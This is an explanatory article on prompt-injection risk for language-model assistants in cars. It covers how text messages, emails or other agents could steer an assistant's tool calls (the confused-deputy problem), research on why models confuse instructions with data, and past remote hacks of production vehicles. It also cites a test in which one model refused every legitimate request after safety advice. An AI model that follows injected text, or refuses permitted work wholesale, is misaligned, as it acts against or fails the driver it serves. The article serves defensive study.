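# Prompt injection risks when language models gain access to vehicle systems

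## How a language-model assistant reaches a car's hardware

Prompt injection is text, sound or an image that a language model reads as material to process but follows as an instruction. Car engineers now have to deal with it because carmakers are replacing fixed voice commands with language-model assistants, which run in the car or connect to it, answer the driver and can request actions. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026), a study from BMW's research group and the Technical University of Munich, lists assistants from BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz and notes that such systems can already operate the climate control, windows and lighting.

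The same assistants read untrusted content, which is anything that neither the driver nor the maker wrote. When Google began bringing its Gemini model to cars, product manager Agnihotri (2026) wrote in *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* that Gemini would turn up the heat and switch on the defroster if a driver mentioned that the cabin was foggy and freezing. It would also summarise the driver's new text messages, which any stranger with the driver's number can send, and would later get access to Gmail and Calendar.

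### The car's computers and networks

A car contains dozens of control units (ECUs), small computers that each run one part of the vehicle, such as the brakes, the lights or the door locks. They depend on each other's data. For example, the unit that tilts the passenger-side mirror towards the kerb needs a signal from the transmission when the driver selects reverse. A separate wire for every such signal would take a lot of copper, so in 1983 Bosch began work on a shared line, the controller area network (CAN) bus, which reached production cars in 1991.

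Every unit on a CAN bus receives every message. A message carries a label, which also sets its priority, and a few bytes of data. The standard provides no encryption and no way to prove who sent a message, so a control unit generally acts on a well-formed message from any device on the same bus unless the maker has added a check.

Most cars have several internal networks, and a computer called the gateway controls which messages may pass between them. The head unit, the computer behind the central screen, runs navigation, media, apps and usually the assistant's in-car software. A cellular link connects the car to the maker's servers, called the back end, which can send commands and software to cars. When an owner unlocks the doors from a phone app, the request goes from the phone to the back end, over the cellular link to the car, and then onto an internal network.

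### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a driver says "I'm cold" in a car that runs Android Automotive, Google's operating system for head units. The system is a convenient example because much of its documentation is public, and Android Authority reports that Gemini controls car functions through it.

According to Google's help page, the driver starts the assistant by saying a wake phrase, tapping the screen or holding a button on the steering wheel. Speech recognition then turns the sound into words. The microphone also picks up recordings and passengers, including children.

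The language model then receives those words together with the maker's standing instructions, a list of available tools, the earlier conversation, any message or web page that the assistant has fetched, and perhaps the car's speed and cabin temperature. "I'm cold" doesn't name a function, so the model has to infer that the driver wants a warmer cabin and choose between turning on the heater, turning on the seat heating and closing an open window. Models do not yet do this reliably. On CAR-bench, a test of car assistants that Stappen and colleagues cite, even frontier reasoning models succeeded consistently on fewer than half of the tasks that required them to resolve an ambiguity.

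If the model chooses the heater, it produces a tool call, which is a structured request to other software. In this case, the request is to set the driver's side of the cabin to 23 degrees. Ordinary code, rather than the model, then reads the request and determines how to handle it.

In Android Automotive, software controls the car by writing to "properties", each of which represents one function. The Android Open Source Project's *Vehicle Properties* uses cabin temperature as an example. If the driver and passenger have separate heating, each zone has its own value, and a write changes only the specified zone. The configuration can include a minimum and a maximum, so ordinary code can reject a temperature outside that range even if the model requests it.

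The operating system also checks whether the app has permission. The Android Open Source Project's permission list reserves climate control for apps that carry the system's own signature or have privileged status. This check establishes which app sent the request but not why, so an assistant with the climate permission has it for every request it makes, no matter whose words led to the request.

Once a change is accepted, the head unit sends it as a request over the vehicle network. An older Android Open Source Project document says a separate microcontroller typically handles access to the CAN bus, though each maker chooses its own design. If the climate system is on a different network from the head unit, the gateway has to let the message through. The control unit responsible for the property then makes the change, according to the Android Open Source Project, such as raising the cabin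 temperature.

| Stage | Kind of software | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Learned model | Anyone whose voice, live or recorded, reaches the microphone |
| Language model | Learned model | The maker, the people in the car, and the author of anything the assistant reads |
| Tool call | Model output, which ordinary code then reads | The model, and so anyone whose text steers it |
| Permission check | Ordinary code | The maker and the developer of the operating system |
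| Gateway | Ordinary code | The maker sets the rules; devices on each network supply the messages |
| Control unit | Ordinary code | The maker and its suppliers write the program; any device on the same bus can send it messages |

The top rows of the table contain the learned models and the places where strangers can supply input. The permission check and everything below it follow fixed rules that an engineer can read and test.

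A carmaker could also give the permission decision to a language model. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on this task with 202 scenarios, each with a transcribed command, details of the speaker, the state of the vehicle and the tools available. The model had to choose one of seven decisions, such as executing the command, refusing it, asking for confirmation or leaving the driver to do it manually. The right choice can depend on the state of the vehicle, since unlocking the doors may be fine in a parked car but wrong at highway speed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose the reference decision in 89.1% of scenarios, and Llama 3.2 3B, which ran locally on a modest graphics card, did so in 40.1%.

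The most important errors occurred in the 161 scenarios where immediate execution was wrong. The three commercial models each approved two or three of these actions, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, approved 22. General safety advice did not help Llama, which stopped approving wrong actions but also refused all 41 requests it should have carried out. The models made these mistakes even though the transcripts were accurate, the information about the speaker was true, and the input contained no outside message or web page. Afroze and colleagues conclude that a layer outside the model must verify permissions and vehicle state before any function runs. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few scenarios, but even an error rate of one or two per cent is hard to accept for door locks.

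### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an attack in which text entered in a web form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the model, as a passenger could by talking to the car. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that it will later process. An early paper, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), demonstrated indirect injection on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications that the researchers built. Indirect injection is the greater concern for cars because the attacker doesn't have to be near the vehicle.

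A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its maker has forbidden, such as instructions for making napalm. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison complains that developers who confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor. However, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as prompt injection if it works by imitating a source with more authority than the user. For a car, it helps to distinguish attacks by whose authority the attacker uses. A driver who jailbreaks the assistant is misusing a car they already control, whereas a stranger whose text message triggers a tool call is using the driver's authority without the driver's consent.

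### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database can never run the text as a command. David C (2025) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The maker's rules, the driver's request and a stranger's text message all arrive in that sequence. Developers can train a model to favour some parts of the sequence, or mark other parts as data, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't separate instructions from data.

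Telephone networks once had the same weakness. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how, in the 1960s, people could make free calls from an AT&T pay phone with a whistle of the right pitch, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. AT&T could change the tones, but that did not solve the general problem.

Developers label the parts of a model's input with markers for the system, the user, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools. Ye and colleagues tested whether the model's internal representation of text follows these labels. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations, using identical text under different labels so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of a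 model's reasoning registered as reasoning largely regardless of the label, with 85% probability when correctly labelled, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the label wrongly attributed everything to the user. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the model inferring who is speaking from the style of the text.

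Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that better training could not close the gap completely. They treat the problem as guessing, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Since the word "the" enters the model as the same vector whoever wrote it, the sets overlap at the input and the error cannot be zero.

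The argument is weaker deeper in the network, where context changes each representation, because Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there without proving it. The error may also be very small even though it is not zero; for example, a distance of 0.98 would give an error of 1%. So the theorem rules out a guarantee from within the model but does not show how often attacks succeed. It also does not cover designs where something outside the model authorises tool calls, like the permission check in the "I'm cold" example.

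Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this separation an open research problem and points out that hostile data can do harm by influencing the details of a tool call, even if the model follows no instructions in the data. If a web page gives a false address for a charging station, an assistant that treats the page purely as data will still navigate to the wrong place.

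### The confused deputy

The assistant then becomes what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

In the car, the assistant is the deputy. Suppose a stranger, who has no permission to touch the climate control, texts the driver a request to turn the heating to maximum. When the driver asks for a summary of new messages, the model treats the stranger's request as the driver's and issues a tool call. The operating system allows the call because it comes from the assistant, which has permission to control the climate. The temperature is within range, the gateway passes an ordinary message from the head unit, and the control unit turns up the heat. The ordinary code works as its engineers intended at every stage, and the fault lies entirely in the model's earlier confusion of the text message with a request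 from the driver.

David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what a confused model can do. On this view, the worst an assistant could do depends on its tools. Unwanted hot air is a nuisance and drains the battery in an electric car, but the same attack would be more serious if the assistant could control the door locks.

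### Cabin assistant, driving model and outside agent

Reports about "AI in cars" often run together three systems with very different physical reach.

The cabin assistant is the system in the "I'm cold" example. It can change the temperature, move windows, switch lights and set a destination, and it can do more only if the maker gives it more tools. It can also cause harm just by distracting the driver, for example by asking question after question or announcing a false engine failure. Stappen and colleagues cite research in which drivers' attention took up to 27 seconds to recover after a voice interaction.

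A driving model steers, brakes and accelerates, or advises a system that does, so its errors can directly cause a collision. Many driver-assistance systems contain no language model, but researchers are developing vision-language models that plan a car's path from camera images and text. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark for such models, reports that a short inserted phrase could override both the camera images and the model's structured reasoning. The researchers placed the phrase directly in the model's prompt to simulate a compromised cloud service or navigation app, so the result does not show how an attacker would get it there.

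An outside agent runs on a phone or a server and holds the owner's login. It sends commands through the manufacturer's back end, as the owner's phone app does, and doesn't need the cabin assistant. It can do whatever the app can, which typically includes locating the car, locking or unlocking it, sounding the horn and, in many models, starting the engine. It normally can't steer or brake the car, but it could enable theft. Because the agent uses a valid login, its commands pass the back end's login check even when they result from a prompt injection.

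Outside agents can also contact the cabin assistant directly, for example to confirm a restaurant booking. The assistant's tools then limit what those agents can affect in the car. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard for such exchanges, verifies which agent sent a message but leaves the receiving agent to judge the content. Stappen and colleagues point out that the protocol does not distinguish instructions that originated with a human from those that originated with another agent, and that both enter the assistant's input with equal privilege.

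## What remote hacks of production cars have shown

Researchers took remote control of production cars long before those cars had language models. They used conventional software flaws, but they had to get past the same barriers that stand between an assistant and the hardware: the head unit, the gateway, the control units and, for phone commands, the manufacturer's back end. Their work shows which of these barriers have failed and what an attacker could do afterwards.

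The results don't transfer directly to assistants. An attacker who runs their own code on a head unit can try to send any message the hardware allows, but one who misleads an assistant can only make it use the tools it already has. A conventional hack may therefore give far more physical control than a prompt injection on the same car.

### From physical access to a phone call

*Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), a joint study by the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego, tested what an attacker could do after connecting to a car's internal network. The researchers could stop the engine, falsify the speedometer, and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. The control units accepted these commands because the CAN bus does not authenticate senders.

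Critics replied that anyone with that much access to a car could simply cut the brake lines. The researchers accepted the point, and in 2011 they looked for ways to break in without touching the car. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues examined a moderately priced sedan. Its maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of them in one year.

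The researchers found several ways to attack the car. An altered song played normally on a PC but made the car's media player send messages of the researchers' choosing. An attacker on a dealership's Wi-Fi network could take over the tool that mechanics plug into cars, and the tool could then infect every car it serviced. An attacker could also get in over Bluetooth, either through a malicious app on the owner's phone or by staying near the running car for about ten hours on average. The researchers could also take over the car from any distance by calling its built-in cellular unit.

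Each of these routes gave the researchers complete control of the car's computer systems. They demonstrated this by making two cars more than 1,000 miles apart chime at the same moment, recording conversations in the cabin, and tracking a car's location. They also unlocked a car, started it and disabled its anti-theft protection so that an accomplice could drive it without a key. The accomplice only drove back and forth because the researchers did not want to break the steering lock.

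A flaw in the music player could affect the brakes because a few control units connected to more than one of the car's several CAN buses, and an attacker could reprogram those units to pass messages across. Checkoway and colleagues had assumed that makers separated the buses for security, but industry experts told them that the usual reasons were bandwidth and ease of integration.

The altered song is also the closest of these attacks to prompt injection, since the player should have treated the file only as music but ran an attacker's instructions. A programmer could find and correct the faulty function in the player, but language models, as the previous section explained, have no equivalent code to fix.

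The researchers told industry and government what they had found and reported that many of the specific flaws had been fixed or soon would be. They did not name the car or publish the details of the attacks.

### The Jeep Cherokee and the first large recall

Security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek first attacked a Ford and a Toyota through a physical connection. Toyota responded that the industry was focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the vehicle. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) then described a remote attack on a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The researchers had compared the designs of many cars and picked the Jeep as one of the three that looked easiest to attack, so it does not represent the average car.

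*Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, which the FBI issued with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that an attacker could reach the car without the driver doing anything. The attacker could connect over Wi-Fi from up to about 100 feet away if the owner had turned on the hotspot, or over the cellular network from anywhere in the country that the carrier covered.

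The Jeep's head unit was connected to both of the car's CAN buses, so no separate network protected the steering or brakes. However, the head unit's main processor, which ran the navigation and media, could send messages on the buses only through a second chip. Valasek and Miller got past this restriction by remotely replacing that chip's software.

At any speed, the hackers could operate the door locks, turn signals, radio and climate control, and falsify the rev counter. At 5 to 10 miles per hour, they could also shut down the engine, disable the brakes and turn the steering wheel. Above that speed, most of the control units ignored diagnostic messages, which mechanics use for testing. Engineers call a fixed rule like this an interlock.

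The interlock limited what Valasek and Miller could do, even though they controlled the head unit and could send messages to every control unit. As a second defence, the brake unit turned off the collision-prevention feature when their braking commands conflicted with those from the real system. They found a way around such checks, but it relied on diagnostic messages and so worked only at low speed.

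However, these defences did not make the car safe. The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) cites a *WIRED* report that the researchers had disabled the transmission remotely and that the driver had to stop and restart the car to recover. Valasek and Miller also warned that an attacker who could falsify the car's speed might defeat the interlock. They said they had put little effort into controlling the car's physical functions because they were focused on gaining access.

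Fiat Chrysler learned of the first flaw in October 2014 and of the cellular route in May 2015. It released a patch on July 16, 2015, and *WIRED* published its story five days later. By July 24 the cellular carrier had blocked that route on its network, and Fiat Chrysler had recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, including Ram pickups and several Dodge and Chrysler models. After the update, the cars no longer accepted incoming network connections.

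NHTSA considered the flaw an unreasonable risk to safety partly because the researchers were about to publish their work. The carrier's block did not prevent short-range attacks, so the recall was still necessary. Owners could install the update from a USB drive that the company mailed to them, or ask a dealer to do it. The FBI pointed out that criminals could use the same method to attack cars by mailing malicious drives to owners.

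### Later cases in which the head unit or gateway failed

*Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) reports that carmakers responded to the Jeep case by separating critical controls from the entertainment system. Separation helps only if an attacker can't change the gateway, the computer that enforces it. The same review describes how researchers installed altered software on a Tesla's gateway and could then send their own messages to the CAN bus. Tesla responded with stricter network access and better authentication.

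Keen Security Lab's *0 Days And Mitigations* (2019) documented flaws in the head units and cellular units of BMW cars. An attacker could exploit some of these flaws remotely, without any action by the driver. BMW confirmed the findings and issued fixes. In 2025 the security firm PCA Cyber Security disclosed flaws in Bluetooth software used in Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda head units. An attacker within Bluetooth range could run code on the head unit and potentially obtain the car's location, cabin audio and contacts.

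The most recent study suggests that some carmakers still let too much pass from the head unit to the rest of the car. In November 2026, Yanbo Xu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published *Head Unit at Risk*, which examined the BYD Qin Plus, the BYD Song Plus and the Lynk & Co 06 Remix. *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars* (Laskov, 2026) summarises two attacks. In one, the researchers monitored a car's data remotely by intercepting its communication with the cloud. In the other, they manipulated driver-assistance functions after compromising only the head unit's operating system.

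The second attack matters because the researchers did not have to break into a separate driving computer. Drivers of many cars switch functions such as lane keeping on and off from the central screen, so the head unit must have some connection to those functions, and an attacker who controls it may be able to use that connection. The danger depends on how far away the attacker can be and which functions they can change, since turning off a lane-departure warning is much less serious than turning the wheel. Laskov does not specify either, and does not mention a repair.

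### When the back end accepts the wrong person

An attacker who can get the maker's servers to send commands to a car doesn't need to break into the car itself. In June 2024, Neiko Rivera, Sam Curry and colleagues found that Kia's web systems did not adequately check whether someone using the dealer functions was a dealer. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) notes that an attacker needed only the car's licence plate number.

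A flaw in Kia's servers affected connected Kias built after 2013. Researchers could use it to locate a car, unlock it, sound the horn and start the engine, and the owner received no warning. They could not control the steering or brakes. Kia fixed the flaw before the researchers published their findings in September 2024.

In January 2025, Curry and Shubham Shah described a similar problem at Subaru. A flaw in a website for Subaru employees gave them access to an account that could look up customers and control their cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could lock, unlock, start and stop a car remotely and retrieve a year of its location history. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of receiving their report in November 2024.

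In both cases the cars correctly carried out a valid command from the maker's own servers, so a better gateway or a separate network for the brakes would not have helped. The damage was limited by which functions the makers offered over the internet, and these did not include steering or braking.

The Kia and Subaru flaws are a closer guide to prompt injection than the Jeep attack, because a misled assistant or outside agent is also limited to the functions available to it. Repair was easier, however, because Kia and Subaru could each fix a faulty check on their own servers and protect every car without a recall.

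### Devices that dealers added

A car can also become vulnerable after it leaves the factory. Axios' *Remote kill switches meant to secure cars could create new risks* (2019) described two products that let an owner track a car and shut it off remotely. Both had default passwords that an attacker could guess, so someone might have been able to immobilise many cars at once.

A much larger case followed in July 2026. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* (2026) estimated that at least 2.2 million cars had a vulnerable Bluetooth device under the dashboard. Dealers had installed the device, which was not part of the carmakers' own systems, to manage their stock and prevent theft. They then offered customers the accompanying app as a paid extra. Many headlines associated the flaw with Honda, Toyota, Mazda, Ford and Jeep because dealers for those brands, mostly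 in Southern California, had sold the cars.

Every device used the same secret key, so once the researchers worked it out, they could control all of them. An attacker up to five yards away could lock or unlock the doors, sound the horn, flash the headlights, or prevent a parked car from starting, but could not stop a running engine. The device stayed active even if the buyer declined to pay for the app, so many owners did not know they had it.

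In *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six of these systems and found critical flaws in three. The other three had robust security, so the flaws were not inherent in controlling a car by Bluetooth. Installers had spliced the vulnerable systems into sensitive wiring, including the door-lock and ignition circuits and the CAN bus.

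The researchers told the vendor in January 2025, and it released an update 18 months later. Each owner has to install the update through the app, but many don't know that the device exists. The vendor said it had not seen anyone use the flaw to break into or steal a car (DeGeurin, 2026, *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*).

| Case | Who could reach the system | Boundary that failed | What the researchers controlled | Repair |
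|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed sedan, 2010 | Someone connected to the internal network | Control units accepted messages without proof of the sender | Engine, brakes, displays | No single patch, since the weakness is in the design of the CAN bus |
| Unnamed sedan, 2011 | Someone with an altered song, a route into a dealership's network, a Bluetooth connection or a telephone | External interfaces, then the links between internal networks | All computer-controlled systems | Fixes for many of the specific flaws |
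| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Anyone on the carrier's national network, or within Wi-Fi range | Head unit with access to both CAN buses | Locks and climate control at any speed; engine, brakes and steering at low speed | Carrier block, software update and recall of about 1.4 million vehicles |
| Kia, 2024 | Anyone on the internet who knew the licence plate | Back end's check on dealer accounts | Location, locks, horn, engine start | Fix on Kia's servers |
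| Subaru, 2025 | Anyone on the internet with basic details of the owner or car | Back end's check on employee accounts | Location history, locks, engine start and stop | Fix on Subaru's servers within a day |
| BYD and Lynk & Co, 2026 | Someone who had compromised the head unit | Separation of the head unit from driver assistance | Some driver-assistance functions | Laskov mentions none |
| Dealer-installed device, 2026 | Anyone within about five yards | Secret key shared by every device | Locks, horn, lights, starting of a parked car | Update that each owner must install |

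### How convenience features opened a path to hardware

Most of these cases began with a feature added for an ordinary reason. The 2011 sedan's media player was on the CAN bus so that it could, for example, play warning chimes and receive software updates. The Jeep's steering accepted commands over the network because the car could park itself. Kia's dealer functions helped dealers set up cars for new customers. Each feature worked, but its designers hadn't treated it as a way for strangers to reach the hardware.

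Automation makes an old flaw in message authentication more dangerous, even when attackers find no new way in. The 2010 researchers did not demonstrate control of the steering. Miller and Valasek were later able to because newer cars had automatic parking and lane keeping, which require the steering unit to accept commands from another computer.

Checkoway and colleagues found another reason designers miss these paths. Almost all the flaws in the 2011 car were where one organisation's software connected to another's. The Bluetooth flaw, for example, was in custom code that linked a widely used Bluetooth library to the rest of the system, and the programmers had apparently misunderstood how the library behaved. Carmakers bought finished components from suppliers, often without access to the source code, so they could check that each part met its specification but could not easily examine how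 the parts might fail when combined.

A language-model assistant adds more of these connections between different companies' components. One company may supply the model, another the operating system and a third the head unit, while the carmaker decides which functions to connect. Each could reasonably assume that another checks whether a request to open the windows came from the driver. The 2011 findings suggest that carmakers should look for vulnerabilities in those assumptions as well as in the model.

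Researchers' advice has changed little. In 2011, Checkoway and colleagues said that a car should refuse new Bluetooth connections unless the driver has put it into pairing mode. In 2026, researchers at UC San Diego recommended requiring a button press inside the car before a new phone can connect to an anti-theft device. Under either rule, an attacker would have to get into the car before connecting.

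### What the vulnerability counts measure

Individual demonstrations show that a boundary can fail, but not where flaws are most common. Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied where they occur in a 2026 paper in *Software Quality Journal*. According to Öz (2026) in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*, they collected 413 automotive vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database, covering January 2022 to September 2024. They checked the records against other security sources and classified each flaw by software type, severity and the stage of development at which it arose.

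About 150 of the flaws (36.2%) were in external applications, which include mobile apps, websites and cloud services. Chip systems and embedded software made up 23.5%, and telematics, which sends and receives data about the car, made up 14.8%. When the researchers analyzed the newer records using the method of an earlier study, which covered 2010 to 2019, they found that the share involving external software had grown. Flaws arose most often during coding, followed by design.

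Nearly two-thirds of the flaws in the study were still outside the external category, and Basu told Öz that not every reported flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to driving controls. The study also can't show what share of cars an attacker could hack. The University of Gothenburg's announcement of the study, *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker*, went further than these findings. It warned of hackers who want to take over the driving remotely, and said that the security holes had moved from the car's computers to apps and cloud services.

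*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* placed 297 of the flaws it studied, or 45.8%, inside the vehicle. About 70% of those, or nearly a third of all the flaws in the study, were in the infotainment system.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because each depends on how researchers find flaws and where they record them. A maker that repairs its own website may never create an entry in a public database, so flaws like those at Kia and Subaru could be more common than their number in a database. Researchers who have a car in front of them can easily spend most of their time on its central screen. Both counts support concern about the systems an assistant would use, since it typically runs on the head unit and may connect to outside services, but neither measures how dangerous each flaw is.

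Basu and colleagues scanned 20 open-source projects used in or for automotive software. Five scanning tools identified 827 vulnerable libraries (reusable software components). Some of the projects shared libraries, so one flaw could affect several products. The 20 projects may not represent the industry, and a product that contains a vulnerable library is not always vulnerable itself.

### What criminals have done so far

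Attackers are known to have used far fewer flaws. Öz reports that the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of exploited flaws listed only 17 car-related ones from the years the study covered. Most of the 413 flaws did not appear in any of the exploitation sources the researchers checked.

In one of the clearest criminal cases, criminals infected head units but were not trying to control the cars. Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road* (2026) describes malware that the security company discovered in June 2026 on Android head units with software from the Chinese company DoFun. The criminals delivered it through the service that normally installs updates, so drivers did not have to click on anything. DoFun says it serves more than 30 million vehicle owners, but that is its customer base, not the number of infections.

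The malware made money by faking ad views. It also turned head units into proxies, which let paying customers make their internet traffic appear to come from someone's car. Drivers might have noticed a slow screen or a poor connection. Kaspersky informed the developer, which then fixed the security problems.

Kaspersky calls this the first documented case of malware reaching head units through an automatic update service. Malware had probably infected head units before. VicOne's *How BADBOX-Linked Malware Turned Automotive Head Units into Proxy Nodes* notes that a March 2025 report on a related criminal operation had already listed aftermarket car entertainment systems among more than a million infected devices. VicOne attributes the 2026 infections to basic failures, such as unencrypted communications and an installer with excessive privileges, rather than a sophisticated new exploit.

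ThaiCERT's *Malware Hijacks Android Car Head Units* (2026) likewise describes the malware's main purpose as advertising fraud and running a proxy network, rather than controlling vehicles directly. But the malware could download and run further code, and TechRadar's *Even connected car head units are being targeted by hackers now* notes that some head units of this type also have vehicle-control functions. The criminals therefore had the kind of access that Xu and colleagues used to alter driver assistance in other cars. They used it to sell internet traffic, perhaps because that had an obvious market.

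Thieves have also attacked car networks to steal cars. In 2023, Ken Tindell of Canis Automotive Labs described devices that thieves connected to a car's wiring from the outside to imitate the messages that allow it to start. The devices exploited the same lack of sender authentication as the 2010 study. The thieves needed physical access to the car and time to remove parts of it, so the method did not threaten anyone on the road.

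None of these publications reports a criminal taking control of a moving car remotely. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no attacks outside research in 2011, and Fiat Chrysler said in 2015 that it knew of no unauthorised remote hack of any of its vehicles. This is somewhat reassuring after 15 years of public demonstrations, but companies can only report attacks they detect, and several of those demonstrated in 2011 gave the driver no sign that anything had happened.

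The demonstrations show that certain security boundaries can fail, but not how often someone will try to cross them, because researchers choose promising targets and work until they succeed. The past rate of attacks may also be a poor guide to how often prompt injection will occur. Valasek and Miller's Jeep paper came from three years of car security work by two experts, while a stranger may only need to write a persuasive message to mislead an assistant.

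## What carmakers let their assistants do, and one crash after a misread command

A stranger can mislead an assistant only through something it reads, and a misled assistant can use only the functions its maker has connected to it. Carmakers publish a good deal about what their assistants can read and do, since these are features they want to sell, but much less about what stops malicious text from triggering those functions.

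### Tesla's Grok

Tesla's assistant gained functions through software updates, so a car whose chatbot couldn't control it one summer could have one that operated its hardware by the next. When Tesla added Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, in July 2025, its release notes stated that Grok "does not issue commands to your car". McDee (2025), in *Grok AI arrives in Tesla cars, but can't do much yet*, explained that a driver who asked Grok to turn up the heat would only get information about the temperature. Tesla's older voice commands, a separate system, still controlled the heating. A prompt injection at that stage might have made Grok tell the driver something false, but it couldn't have moved any part of the car.

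By February 2026 Grok could add and edit navigation destinations. Tessie's *Version 2026.2.6* (2026), a copy of Tesla's release notes, lists navigation as the only car control that Grok supported. The feature worked only when drivers set Grok's personality to "Assistant", not to others such as "Storyteller" or "Unhinged".

The larger change came with the summer update. According to Electrek's item-by-item review of the release notes, *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update* (2026), Grok can now make phone calls, play music, adjust the climate control, open the glovebox and answer questions about the car. *特斯拉车机系统有望接入Grok Bot，打造移动AI工作站*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), reports that Grok can also flip switches in the car's settings menu. Tesla's release notes do not mention this. IT之家 does not list the switches, which would be useful to know because a settings menu can hold both trivial and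 important options.

IT之家 also reports that Musk has confirmed drivers will eventually be able to control Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, by talking to Grok. This control could range from changing the destination to requesting a manoeuvre. Either would connect a cabin assistant to a driving system, so an error in the assistant could affect the driving system.

In September 2026 Tesla gave Grok access to drivers' accounts. The new feature, Connectors, links Grok to a driver's email, calendar and files, according to Bailey's *Grok in your Tesla just got connected to your inbox* (2026). Any user can set up a connector by signing in to a service such as Gmail, according to IT之家's *特斯拉北美车机上线Grok Bot，开车就能语音下单买咖啡、发邮件* (2026). Subscribers to the most expensive plan, SuperGrok Heavy, also get Grok Bot, an agent that can send emails, create calendar entries and pay for the contents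 of an Amazon basket with a saved card. The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026) also lists restaurant bookings through OpenTable and food orders through Uber Eats and DoorDash.

Within about three months, Grok gained control of parts of the cabin and access to an inbox that anyone can email. An email might be able to trigger a cabin function, depending on how Tesla connected the two systems, which its announcements do not explain. Grok Bot runs on a virtual machine in the cloud, but drivers use it through the same Grok screen that controls the car. Tesla could give one model access to both email and the vehicle tools, or it could split them between separate components.

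Some information will probably cross anyway. Before the launch, IT之家 imagined a driver asking Grok Bot to check the calendar, find the meeting place in an email thread and send it to the car's navigation. The example was the site's own rather than Tesla's, but it is an obvious use for the feature. It would also let the email's sender choose the destination in the car's navigation. Even without a language model, the address in an invitation can reach the driver, because Tesla's navigation already suggests destinations from upcoming calendar events.

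Tesla has made one statement about separation beyond listing functions. It says xAI processes the conversations, which remain anonymous to Tesla and are not linked to the driver or the vehicle. This promise concerns privacy and does not limit what Grok can operate, because a car can carry out a tool call even when the conversation is anonymous.

### Gemini in cars with Google built-in

Google offers Gemini in cars through two products. Android Auto runs on the driver's phone and uses the car's screen as a display, while "Google built-in" runs on the car's head unit. More than 250 million cars on the road work with Android Auto, and Google built-in is available in more than 100 models from 16 brands, according to *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android* (Kim, 2026). Google built-in is in fewer cars but has deeper access to the car's systems.

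In April 2026, Gemini began to reach cars with Google built-in. According to Agnihotri, it can draw on text messages, Google Maps, the owner's manual and the state of the battery, and Google plans to add Google Home, its system for controlling household devices. Google also says drivers can adjust seating, among other things, by describing what they want.

General Motors accounts for a large share of the cars. GM (2026) announced that about 4 million of its vehicles in the United States are eligible, including Chevrolets, Buicks, GMCs and Cadillacs from the 2022 model year onwards. The company also promised its own assistant later in 2026, fine-tuned with proprietary vehicle data and integrated more deeply with the car.

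GM TechLink's *Gemini OTA Update for Google built-in* explains to technicians how a four-year-old car gets a language model. It describes Gemini as an option within the existing Google Assistant app, which the car updates from Google's app store. If Gemini runs inside that app, Android's permission check presumably treats its requests like the old assistant's, although Gemini interprets language very differently and reads more of it.

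Owners have to opt in to Gemini, and GM tells technicians not to accept the upgrade on a customer's behalf. Owners can later switch back to Google Assistant, but GM TechLink does not mention a way to keep Gemini's climate control while stopping it from reading messages.

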